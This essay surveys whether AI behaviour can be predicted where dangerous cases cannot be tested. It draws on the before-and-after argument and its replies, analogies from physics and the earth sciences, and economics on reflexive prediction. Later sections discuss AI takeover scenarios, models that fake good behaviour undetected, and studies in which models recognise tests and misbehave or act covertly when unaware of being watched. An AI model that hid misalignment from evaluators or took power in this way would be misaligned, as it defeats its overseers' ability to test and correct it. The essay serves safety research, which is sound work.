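# What a predictive science of AI behaviour would require where the dangerous cases cannot be tested

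## The problem of predicting AI systems that cannot safely be tested

Predicting how an AI system will behave in conditions that nobody can safely test is a central problem of AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Engineers usually find the faults in a new machine by letting it fail where the damage is limited, such as on a test track or in a small first release, and then changing the design. They might not be able to do this with a system powerful enough to overpower its makers, because the failure they needed to learn from could be irreversible. Their confidence in the system would have to come from tests on weaker systems, or on the same system under tighter constraints, plus some reason to believe that the results still applied.

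### How developers train and test a model

A large AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output. The parameters start out random. Developers have the network predict the next word or piece of a word in text from an enormous collection, and after each prediction they adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of predictions, the model can continue almost any kind of text. Developers then refine it for the work they want it to do, a stage called post-training. They train it on example answers, or they score its own answers and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely (reinforcement learning).

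Nobody in this process writes down how the model should make decisions. Developers can read every parameter of the finished model and still not know what it will do with an unfamiliar input, so they test it. An evaluation is a test that measures either a capability, meaning what the system can do when it tries, or a propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice. For example, a capability evaluation might measure whether a model can write working malicious code, and a propensity evaluation might measure how often it does so when it could refuse.

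The mathematics of measuring capability is more settled than that of measuring propensity. In item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, each task has a difficulty *b* and each test-taker an ability *θ*. The simplest version puts the chance of success at 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and always rises with ability. Propensities need a different model because too much caution can spoil a task, as can too little. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado et al., 2026) therefore gives each task a lower and an upper bound instead of a single difficulty, in a model that includes a standard capability model as a special case. The researchers tested it on four traits: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Among systems with similar capabilities,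 differences in these traits led to predictable differences in performance. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides more test material of this kind and a procedure for moving an AI model along a trait's scale, from −3 to +3, by changing its standing instructions.

A trait score of this sort describes a model under conditions like those of the test. Even for ordinary uses, it is uncertain whether the score applies under other conditions. According to Computer Weekly's article *Second ever international AI safety report published*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, warns of an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world.

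A regime is a range of conditions within which the same causes dominate and the same regularities hold. Liquid water and steam, for example, are different regimes. Extrapolation is prediction outside the conditions in which data were gathered, and it tends to work much better within a regime than across the edge of one. The untested critical regime is the set of conditions in which an AI system, or a group of them, could cause irreversible catastrophe if it tried, so we cannot explore it by trial and error. We cannot tell from an estimate of a model's risk aversion on everyday tasks whether the model would be equally risk-averse there.

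### The before-and-after argument

The best-known case for thinking that this extrapolation will fail comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They set it out in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and, at more length, in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. Alignment, in their usage and most other people's, means getting an AI system to have the goals its developers intend. The argument has four steps:

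1. Developers have to align a system before it is able to kill them or to resist being changed.
2. The alignment then has to hold afterwards, when the system, or a set of systems, could kill everyone.
3. The two situations differ in what the system can truthfully believe. Beforehand it has no realistic option of taking over. Afterwards it has one, and can see that it does.
4. Any inference from the earlier situation to the later one therefore runs through a theory of how AI minds work and how they change, and nobody can test that theory in the place where it has to be right.

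They give the example of a co-worker called Bob, whom you are considering making dictator of your country. You might first appoint him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses the post. But the townspeople are watching him, and they can still beat him up and refuse him the real job, so his good conduct shows little about what he would do if he had an army and could intimidate parliament.

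Researchers could try to make a weak system believe that it holds a decisive weapon and train it not to use the weapon. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system weak enough to be fooled this way is different from one that has built the weapon itself and understands it in detail. Researchers could also read the system's internal states and predict what state a real opportunity would produce. That might work with a good enough theory of cognition, but the prediction would then depend on the theory, and a system that designs its own successors may produce minds unlike any that researchers have studied. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even Newtonian mechanics, with its huge record of success, breaks down at speeds its founders never observed. They conclude that nobody should be pushing AI as far as it will go.

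### Whether a critical moment arrives

People often sum all this up with the phrase "first critical try". In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) counts any act that rests on an assumption as a critical try if it would be disastrous for the assumption to be false. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to deadly poison, but nobody minds because poison is so improbable, so showing that a failure would be final does not show that it is likely.

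Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, ties the problem to what he calls a decisive strategic advantage. Roughly, an AI or group of AIs has this advantage if it could kill or disempower all humans by trying to. The four versions of it differ a good deal in how avoidable they are. A *unilateral* advantage belongs to a single agent that could take over without help from other AIs. He thinks people can and should prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any one system. But the rest of the world may need AI to stay strong, since defending against a superhuman hacker might take a superhuman defender. Such AIs, attackers and defenders alike, could then hold a *coordination* advantage, meaning that they would succeed if they all acted together and that they are able to arrange it.

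Cutting the channels between agents might prevent coordination, but the agents could still have a *short-term correlation advantage*, meaning that several separate attempts to grab power within a short time would be enough to succeed. A war might trigger such attempts by making them newly worthwhile for all the agents at once. With a *long-term correlation advantage*, separate attempts would be enough even if they were spread over a long period. This is easier to avoid, because people who have six months between one escaped system and the next can deal with the first.

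So the argument does not need a single superintelligence, which was probably its most contestable assumption. Carlsmith thinks some set of AI agents will likely hold a coordination advantage eventually if development continues unabated. He also notes that the chance of a successful takeover may rise gradually from one system to the next, with no single critical day, and that people might not notice when a takeover became possible.

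In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist then working on alignment at OpenAI, objects mainly to the book's "binary" outlook. He sees no sharp before and after, because capabilities have so far grown fast but continuously, different skills have passed the human level at different times, and the people defending against AI get better tools along the way. Yudkowsky replies in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that the space probe Mars Observer also travelled to Mars gradually, and NASA still lost it. He seems right that gradual progress still leads from failures people can study to failures they cannot, though it might well affect how much they learn on the way.

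### Whether the jump has to be large

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to an earlier list of Yudkowsky's arguments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano denies that current methods require developers to align a weak system once and rely on that alignment carrying over to a stronger one, as Step 2 seems to imply. He argues that they can keep training as intelligence gradually increases. A participant in the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* similarly observes that the techniques used on GPT-3 don't need to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only need techniques that work for each step from one model to the next.

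Barak applies this to Bob, replying in the discussion under his post that there will be many Bobs. They will do an intern's work, then a manager's, then perhaps run a real town and a real province. The final Bob would come as a surprise only if all the earlier ones had hidden their intentions perfectly while being imperfect at everything else. Barak instead expects visible failures that grow in size, though he allows that people might explain them away.

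Another participant in the same discussion describes a case in which the small steps do not help. Suppose AI systems that fake good behaviour can do so undetected above some capability level *X*, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level *Y*. Researchers can then study fakers only below *X*, but their methods have to work all the way up to *Y*. The fakers they catch may also be unrepresentative, because they are the kind that gets caught. Nobody knows how wide the gap between *X* and *Y* is, or whether it exists. The problem already matters in a small way. According to another comment on the 2026 reassessment, the AI company Anthropic checks its models for hidden misalignment with methods that rely heavily on the models' inability to hide it, and that inability is getting harder to count on.

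### Whether a real opportunity changes behaviour

The difference in step 3 is real, almost by definition, but its effect on behaviour is less clear. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith says he can be quite confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, even though the friend has never had the chance. A participant in the discussion of Barak's post gives the more ordinary example that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky gives an opposing example in the 2026 essay. Lending someone ten dollars will not show whether to trust them with a billion, he argues, because they can work out when stealing is worth it.

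These examples suggest opposite conclusions because people bring different background knowledge to each. People know what makes machines fail, and those causes are mostly absent in Australia. They also have long experience of friends, including friends who did get the chance. They have little experience of AI systems, and none of systems that could have taken over.

Carlsmith does not think the example of the friend settles the question for AI, and he lists five things that make the step from safe tests to dangerous cases harder. Developers may be unable to judge whether behaviour is good even in safe tests. They may recognise good behaviour but fail to produce it. Some inputs are unavailable for reasons other than danger. For example, developers cannot test how a model would react to the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number used as a code-breaking challenge, without having the factors.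 The model may be working against them, for instance by recognising when it is being tested. Developers also do not understand the model's internal workings well. But Carlsmith counts the number of possible experiments as an advantage. Researchers can run an AI agent through many safe situations at computer speed, retrain it, and run it through them again, which no psychologist can do with a person.

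### How much evidence carries over

Christiano's central objection is that Yudkowsky conflates two claims: that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, and that nobody can learn anything about it from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepts the first claim and rejects the second. Researchers already have toy versions of alignment failures to study, unmet standards for understanding a model's internals, and open theoretical questions. But nothing forces them to finish this work, since companies can build valuable products without solving alignment. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science. He also concedes that some of the highest-level questions are likely to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning.

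Yudkowsky denies holding the second claim. In the 2026 essay he grants that engineers learned a great deal before launching their probes, but says that it was not enough. NASA had earlier missions to learn from when it built the $813 million Mars Observer, and it understood the physics and chemistry extremely well. It still lost contact with the probe after eleven months in space, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. No ground test had reproduced eleven months in space. Being able to make repairs after launch does not remove the difficulty either. In 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery, and the update overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could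 receive no further corrections.

The moon landing is a counterexample, which Carlsmith cites as a complex technical feat that worked first time. He says people manage such feats by practising in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough. Apollo 10 took a lander to within about fifteen kilometres of the lunar surface two months before Apollo 11 touched down. NASA relied on the same physics for the moon landing and for the mission it lost, so citing more space missions is unlikely to settle the matter for either side.

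The remaining question is how much preparation with weaker systems helps. In the discussion beneath Yudkowsky's essay, the alignment researcher Sam Marks accepts that there will be critical tries. He holds that the chance of catastrophe at each one depends substantially on how much time people have to prepare with weaker systems, how well they prepare, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones in the ways that matter. He expects to disagree with Yudkowsky about the size of this effect, and says the essay does nothing to establish it. He has a point. The before-and-after argument shows that safe tests are not a fair sample of dangerous conditions, which rules out any simple statistical guarantee, but it leaves open how much a good theory could compensate for this. The replies to the argument do not show that anyone has such a theory for AI.

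### Four sciences that predict what they cannot test

Other fields have long faced versions of this problem. The United States halted explosive nuclear testing in 1992. Since then, its weapons scientists have had to judge without such tests whether the warheads in its stockpile, some of them decades old, would still explode as designed.

Climate scientists must predict how temperature, rainfall and sea level will respond to more carbon dioxide than anyone has measured in the open air. They have only one Earth and cannot rerun its climate, and waiting for the result would defeat the purpose of predicting it.

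Earthquake hazard analysts must estimate how violently the ground under a particular dam or power station could shake, including shaking that might occur only once in ten thousand years. They cannot produce a great earthquake as a test, and instruments have been recording them for little more than a century.

Scientists who assess a nuclear waste repository must predict whether radioactive material buried hundreds of metres down will reach people at the surface, over periods as long as a million years. No experiment can cover more than a tiny fraction of that time, and written history goes back only about five thousand years.

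## Why physical sciences can predict beyond their tests

Plutonium-239, one of the longer-lived materials in nuclear waste, loses half its atoms every 24,000 years. Nobody has watched it for even one per cent of that time, yet repository scientists can say with great confidence that less than a trillionth of it will be left after a million years. Physicists have heated, compressed and dissolved radioactive materials and found that the rate of this kind of decay hardly changes. They also know that this is because the energies that hold a nucleus together are vastly larger than any that heat or chemistry in a rock can supply. Scientists can therefore predict the decay far beyond the period they have measured, because the process does not change as time passes.

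### Relations that survive a change of conditions

The philosopher James Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a relation between quantities *invariant* if it would still hold when other things changed. The range of changes under which it holds is its *domain of invariance*. He uses barometer readings and storms as an example of a relation that can break. If falling air pressure is the only cause of both storms and low barometer readings in some region, the readings predict storms very well. But if someone nails the needle at "low", this doesn't cause a storm, and the reading no longer predicts one.

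An intervention, in Woodward's sense, changes one quantity and leaves the other causes of the outcome alone. The gas law *PV* = *nRT* holds under interventions. If you heat a sealed, rigid container of gas from 300 to 330 kelvin, the pressure rises by ten per cent, as the law predicts. Woodward stresses that holding when background conditions change is much weaker evidence. Suppose every coin in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day was a dime. That would have stayed true wherever Mars was, but putting a penny in the pocket would not have turned it into a dime.

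Both points matter for AI evaluations. Suppose that models with good scores on a safety test have so far behaved well in use. The scores and the behaviour may go together because something else, such as the model's goals, produces both. In that case, training a model on the test questions may raise its score without changing whatever produces the good behaviour. Researchers may also find that the score holds up when they reword the questions, but this is little evidence that a model will still behave well once it has an opportunity to do harm.

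Invariance comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) compares Hooke's law, *F* = −*kX*, which gives the force a spring exerts when stretched a distance *X*, with Newton's law of gravity, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*². Hooke's law fails if the spring is stretched too far. Newton's law holds over an enormous range of masses and distances, but fails where the effects of general relativity become important. People tend to reserve the term "law of nature" for relations that have a precise mathematical form and hold over a very wide range of conditions.

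A predictive science of AI might not need laws that grand. An engineer can rely on a spring for decades knowing only its stiffness and how far it can safely stretch. That safe range is the domain of validity of the simple relation between force and stretch. Engineers usually find its limit by ruining some springs. The equivalent test of an AI in the dangerous cases could be a catastrophe, so the limit would have to come from a deeper theory that explains when the simpler relation fails.

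### Newton and the orbit of Mercury

Without the deeper theory, a relation can hold for centuries with very little sign of where it will fail. By the late nineteenth century, astronomers knew that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the sun was shifting by about 43 arcseconds a century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more than Newtonian mechanics allowed. Newtonian mechanics fitted almost everything else, yet at nine tenths of the speed of light, its formula gives less than a third of a body's true kinetic energy.

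In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens promising humanity great wealth if it completes an interstellar delivery and destruction if it fails. Scientists discover Newtonian mechanics and ask permission to launch. A regulator would have to refuse because Mercury's orbit didn't fit the theory, despite the theory's many successful predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares think a realistic regulator probably couldn't tell that it should refuse. History supports their view, since astronomers had already explained an anomaly in the orbit of Uranus by finding Neptune, so it was reasonable to look for another unseen planet near Mercury before giving up on Newton.

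I don't think the regulator needed Mercury, though.

 

Mercury travels at about 47 kilometres a second, roughly a six-thousandth of the speed of light, so a delivery near light speed would have been thousands of times faster than any planet on which astronomers had checked the theory. A rule against trusting the theory outside the tested range of speeds would have been right in this case. But the same sort of rule would have stopped Newton from applying what he knew about falling objects to the moon, where it worked. The rule also requires knowing that speed is the variable that matters, and nobody knows what the equivalent variable is for AI systems.

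### When a small test can stand in for a large case

A test can differ from the real case in almost every visible way and still predict it, if the differences cancel. Takeuchi (2023), in *Quantum viscosity and the Reynolds similitude in quantum liquid He-II*, states the classic example: two flows with the same geometry but different sizes are physically identical if they have the same Reynolds number. This number compares a fluid's inertia with its viscosity, or internal friction:

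Re = *ρVL*/*μ*

Here *ρ* is the density, *V* the speed, *L* a characteristic length such as the diameter of a pipe, and *μ* the viscosity. Water has a density of about 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre and a viscosity of about 0.001 pascal-seconds, which gives:

- for water at 1 m/s in a 10 cm pipe, Re = 1,000 × 1 × 0.1 / 0.001 = 100,000
- for water at 10 m/s in a 1 cm pipe, Re = 1,000 × 10 × 0.01 / 0.001 = 100,000

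An engineer can therefore use the small pipe to find the pressure needed to push water through the large one. Water at this speed loses about 9,000 pascals of pressure over ten diameters of a smooth 1 cm pipe. Pressure differences in similar flows are proportional to *ρV*², and the water in the large pipe moves a tenth as fast, so the engineer divides by 100 and predicts a loss of 90 pascals.

Testing the small pipe at 10 cm/s would have been easier but much less useful. The Reynolds number would have been 1,000, and flow in a pipe is smooth below about 2,300 and turbulent above about 2,900. Extending the friction formula for smooth flow to the large pipe's Reynolds number of 100,000 gives a pressure loss of about 3 pascals, which is nearly thirty times too low.

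The method works because physicists know what the flow depends on. Density, speed, length and viscosity involve three basic units (mass, length and time), and the Reynolds number is essentially the only way to combine the four quantities so that all the units cancel. Any unitless feature of the flow, such as the pressure loss divided by *ρV*², can therefore depend only on that number. The argument fails if physicists leave out a quantity that affects the flow. Rough walls, for example, add another length, so a proper test would need to scale down the bumps along with the pipe.

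Fast-moving objects compress the air around them, so engineers must also match the Mach number, which is the object's speed divided by the speed of sound. NASA's *Similarity Parameters* calls it "completely incorrect" to measure an object's drag coefficient at 200 miles an hour and apply it at twice the speed of sound.

Matching the Reynolds number and the Mach number at once is often impractical. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Similarity in Wind Tunnel Testing* (2002) considers an aircraft taking off at 200 miles an hour and a wind tunnel with the same top speed. With ordinary air in the tunnel, the model would have to be about as big as the aircraft. Engineers instead match the Reynolds number and neglect the Mach number at low speeds, and may do the reverse at high speeds. They then estimate the effect of the mismatch.

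AI researchers also face a mismatch, between fake opportunities to seize power and real ones, but unlike aircraft engineers they have no established way to estimate how much it matters. Even in physics, the argument from similitude has to be checked again for unfamiliar materials. Takeuchi, for example, proposes an experiment to test whether Reynolds similitude applies at all to superfluid helium, which can flow without ordinary viscosity.

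Biologists usually have to manage without such a number. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on using animals to predict effects in humans, identifies two difficulties. The first is justifying the inference when the animal differs from people in relevant ways. The second is knowing that the animal is suitable when little is known about the human case. This second difficulty risks being circular, because knowing enough about humans to choose the right animal might make the animal unnecessary. The paper proposes a solution called "comparative process tracing". Roughly, researchers work out the steps by which a drug acts in a rat, then compare rats and humans at the steps where they are most likely to differ.

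In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott thinks that many problems in research on language models are also questions about the limits of extrapolation. The comparison with toxicology is helpful, but a toxicologist can examine human liver cells before giving anyone a drug, while nobody can examine the parts of an AI system that does not exist yet.

### How the four sciences compare with AI

| | Nuclear weapons | Climate | Earthquakes | Waste repositories | AI |
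|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the governing laws known? | Largely | Yes for air flow and radiation; clouds need approximations | Yes for how waves travel; no for when a fault ruptures | Largely, but local rock properties are uncertain | The training rule is known; laws of behaviour are not |
| Can parts be tested? | Yes, without a nuclear explosion | Yes, such as how gases absorb heat | Partly, such as friction between rocks | Yes, such as corrosion of containers | Yes, but it is unclear which parts matter |
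| Is there an archive of full-scale events? | About 1,200 US tests | Weather records and traces of past climates | Many earthquakes, but few great ones on any one fault | No, only partial substitutes in nature | Many released models, none in the critical regime |
| Does the object change while people study it? | Slowly, as parts age | Yes, over decades | Slowly, as strain builds up | Slowly, but greatly over a million years | Yes, with new models within months |
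| Does it respond to being studied? | No | No, though people may change their emissions | No | No | It can, if a model recognises a test |

The last row shows the clearest difference. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change its behaviour, and no warhead or fault has anything like it. In the other rows, the physical sciences do less well than one might expect.

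Climate models calculate the movement of air on a grid, and many clouds are smaller than a grid cell. Modellers represent these clouds with simplified formulas and tune their parameters so that the model matches the observed climate. Because of this tuning, the match is weaker evidence that the formulas will hold in a warmer climate. Running several models shows only some of this uncertainty.

Seismologists have no usable law for predicting when a fault will rupture. In 1985 scientists at the US Geological Survey forecast that an earthquake of about magnitude 6 would strike Parkfield, California, by 1993, but it did not come until 2004. Hazard analysts mostly estimate how often strong shaking occurs over the long run instead of predicting when it will occur.

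*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, meaning show it to be true. Such systems are open, so the result depends on inputs and assumptions that scientists know only in part. A groundwater model, for instance, needs the properties of blocks of rock many metres across, but most measurements come from much smaller samples. Different models may also fit the same data equally well, and two errors in one model may cancel out.

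Modellers often tune a model to one part of their data and check it against the rest. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the check usually fails and the modellers tune again, so the eventual fit is "forced". They cite a review of five models that researchers revisited years later. None had predicted the future accurately. They worried mainly about using such models to justify decisions like the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, but they add that the same is no doubt true of many AI models.

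Taken strictly, the argument is too broad, because it applies to every general claim about nature, including the decay rate of plutonium. Oreskes and colleagues accept that no such claim can ever be certain. The five failed forecasts are a better reason for concern, though five is a small number. In place of verification, Oreskes and colleagues propose confirmation by degrees, in which trust in a model grows as it passes more checks of more varied kinds. That seems a reasonable standard for AI too.

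The table understates one advantage of the earth sciences, which is that the uncertain parts of their models are constrained by well-established physics. A bad cloud formula can make a climate model's warming estimate badly wrong, but the model still has to conserve energy. AI researchers know of no comparable constraint on how an AI model's goals might change.

### Staying close to what has been tested

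Weapons scientists also limit how far they need to extrapolate. In 2009 a committee of the US National Research Council considered whether the weapons laboratories could certify a proposed new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, without exploding one. The committee concluded in *QMU and the RRW Program* that any certifiable design would have to be "close" to designs in the archive of past tests, with adequate margins against failure. Experiments would have to bridge any gaps. The committee much preferred a design between two successfully tested ones to a design beyond them all.

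Untested designs have worked before. The United States never tested the Hiroshima bomb before using it, and the designers of the bomb tested at the Trinity site predicted its yield to within a factor of two without data from any earlier nuclear explosion. Present standards are much stricter. The archive of 1,200 tests includes valuable failures, but only a small fraction of the tests bear directly on any one warhead.

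The direction of a change matters as well as its size. The committee wanted new designs to move away from "cliffs", thresholds near which a small change in conditions causes a large change in outcome. But a change that moves a warhead away from one cliff can move it toward another. Adding plutonium can make the first stage more certain to deliver enough energy, but it may also make a nuclear explosion more likely if the surrounding explosive accidentally goes off at a single point.

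The National Academies committee found that the laboratories had no agreed measure of closeness. It suggested adapting statistical measures such as the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a new case lies from a group of earlier cases relative to how much those cases vary. For a single quantity, this is the difference from the group's average divided by the group's standard deviation. A 10-gram difference is small if the tested designs vary by a kilogram and very large if they vary by a gram. Somebody still has to decide which quantities to measure.

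For AI models, that decision is hard. Comparing parameters does not work well, because reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the network's behaviour, while a small amount of further training can change behaviour substantially. Comparing test scores avoids this problem but covers only what the tests cover. Any measure based on the model alone also gives a distance of zero between the same model before and after it gains a chance to take over, so a useful measure would have to include the model's situation.

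The European Union already uses a rough version of closeness. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, relaxes some duties for models that count as "similarly safe or safer". These duties include publishing summaries of safety work, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and independent external evaluation, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The comparison rests partly on benchmark scores, according to the same wiki page.

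This is sensible for a slightly smaller version of a model that has already passed a full assessment, but it does not help with a model more capable than any before it. For the replacement warhead, the government relaxed its demand for a high yield from a light weapon, which let designers move further from the cliffs. AI companies compete on capability, so their new models tend to move towards any cliffs that exist.

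### What AI researchers can measure

In one respect AI researchers are much better off than the other scientists in the table. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," write Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. In its simplest form, the rule that changes a network's parameters *θ* at each step of training is:

*θ*(*t*+1) = *θ*(*t*) − *η*∇*L*(*θ*(*t*))

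*L* measures the network's error, ∇*L* is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. Researchers with access to the training run can record every parameter, internal signal and step.

An AI researcher can copy a model, alter one internal signal, and compare the copy with the original, which geologists cannot do with a body of rock. Oreskes and colleagues point out that drilling enough holes to measure the rock completely could change how water flows through it, and that perfect knowledge would mean mining it out. Woodward's interventions are routine in AI research, though they are impossible on the climate and very expensive on a warhead.

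Simon and colleagues therefore see complexity, rather than secrecy, as the main obstacle to a theory. Billions of parameters interact, and the training data cannot be described simply. Knowing the training rule is not enough for a theory, much as knowing how molecules collide is not enough for a weather forecast. A released model is also the kind of open system that worried Oreskes and colleagues, since its behaviour depends on users, tools and other AI systems that its developers did not record.

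Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics, the theory they hope for, to include a statement of where it stops working, as branches of physics do. They expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of the large ones. AI researchers would then know where the theory applies, at least for the mostly aggregate quantities it is meant to predict, such as how well a network performs after training. How a particular model would use a real opportunity to take power is a much more specific question.

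## Whether AI is more like physics or economics as a thing to predict

A hurricane takes the same path whatever forecasters publish. But a published forecast that a bank will fail can cause it to fail, because depositors who believe the forecast will withdraw their money. The bank is a *reflexive target*: its behaviour changes because someone predicts, measures or regulates it. Economists deal with reflexive targets constantly, while physicists rarely do. AI models are reflexive in some respects, so economists' experience may show which predictions about them will hold up.

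### The Lucas critique

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that in nearly a century of British data, wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Many economists concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. A simple formula from later theory shows why this stops working:

*u* = *u*\* − (*π* − *π*ᵉ)

Here *u* is unemployment, *u*\* is the rate it settles at in the long run, *π* is inflation and *π*ᵉ is the inflation people expect. Suppose *u*\* is 5% and everyone expects 2% inflation. If the government pushes inflation to 4%, firms mistake the extra price rises for stronger demand and hire more workers, so unemployment falls to 3%. Once people expect 4%, unemployment returns to 5%, but inflation stays at 4%. Something like this happened in the United States. In 1969 unemployment was about 3.5% and inflation about 5.5%, but by 1975 unemployment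 was about 8.5% and inflation about 9%.

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted the breakdown in the late 1960s. In 1976 Robert Lucas turned it into a general criticism of economic forecasting. He argued that people base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so a relation that economists estimate under one policy may not hold under another. He wanted them to build models on things that policy does not change, such as what people want and what firms can produce. In Woodward's terms, Lucas wanted relations that are invariant under changes of policy.

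An AI company changes policy in this sense if it starts releasing only models with good safety scores. Its staff then have a reason to train models to score well, and the scores may stop predicting good behaviour.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put this problem into mathematical form for machine learning. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. Let *θ* stand for the settings of a predictive model and *D*(*θ*) for the data the world produces once people use that model. The settings *θ*ₛ are *performatively stable* if no other settings would do better on the data that *θ*ₛ itself brings about:

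*θ*ₛ = the *θ* that minimises the average loss *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*), for data *z* from *D*(*θ*ₛ)

Suppose, for example, that an app predicts the travel time on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high. If the app predicts *θ* minutes, the journey actually takes 60 − 0.5*θ*. A prediction of 60 minutes empties the road, and the journey takes 30. If the app then predicts 30, the journey takes 45. Repeating this gives journeys of 37.5 and then 41.25 minutes, and the times eventually settle at 40, which is the stable prediction.

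With more responsive drivers, the journey might take 100 − 1.5*θ* minutes. A prediction of 40 is still stable, but the app won't reach it by always predicting the last result. If it starts at 42, the results are 37, 44.5 and 33.25, each further from 40. Predicting the average of all past results would still work. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for any learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

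A stable prediction can still be a bad one to make. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely and the prediction more accurate. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) therefore distinguishes learning, which improves a prediction by finding patterns in the data, from steering, which improves it by changing the data.

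Goodhart's law, a related idea, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing in the 1970s about attempts to control the money supply. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating performative prediction as a new name for Goodhart's law. The bank's forecast, for instance, becomes more accurate when people use it, whereas a measure under Goodhart's law becomes less accurate.

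The useful standard for AI is probably stability, meaning that a safety test still predicts behaviour after developers have trained models with its results in mind and after the models have processed text about it. A good record on earlier models doesn't establish that a test meets this standard.

### How often models recognise a test

The most direct way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask the model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models questions such as whether someone would use the output or merely score it. Depending on the model, they found a 76% to 89% chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its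 family. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, had already found that evaluation awareness increases regularly with model size.

These figures show what models can recognise when asked, and they are reliable only if the models answer honestly. They also depend on the method. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations came from which AI model took part. The original model's influence persisted even after a new model had rewritten the last several messages, which limits attempts to disguise tests by replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does.

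Researchers can instead look for unprompted awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for it in the answers and internal signals of six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of awareness. Yet a simple measurement of the internal signals, taken at the best point in each network, distinguished tests from real conversations more than 70% of the time, in the same sense as above. The strength of the signal on a given question barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested.

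Measurements of this sort face a serious objection. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that they respond overwhelmingly to the tidy layout of benchmark questions and fail on free-form text. Heidari and colleagues took their test questions from benchmarks and their real ones from chat logs, so layout could explain much of their result. However, they found the signal by comparing prompts that differed mainly in whether they announced a real user or an AI evaluator.

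The figures for the most capable models come mainly from their developers. Anthropic has one AI system examine a model's internal signals in simulated scenarios, and another judge whether the model treats the scenario as a test in a way that shapes a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the second system found this in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, because the 43% would be harmless if the model only became more formal.

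### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To find out whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, researchers can strengthen or weaken the internal signals associated with that awareness, a technique called steering. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes Anthropic's use of steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where weakening signals for fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. Steering can have side effects, so reduced test awareness may not account for all of the increase in misbehaviour.

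Other results are less uniform, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several of them. When Abdelnabi and Salem steered evaluation awareness in 2025, the effects differed between models in size and direction. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly, but Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

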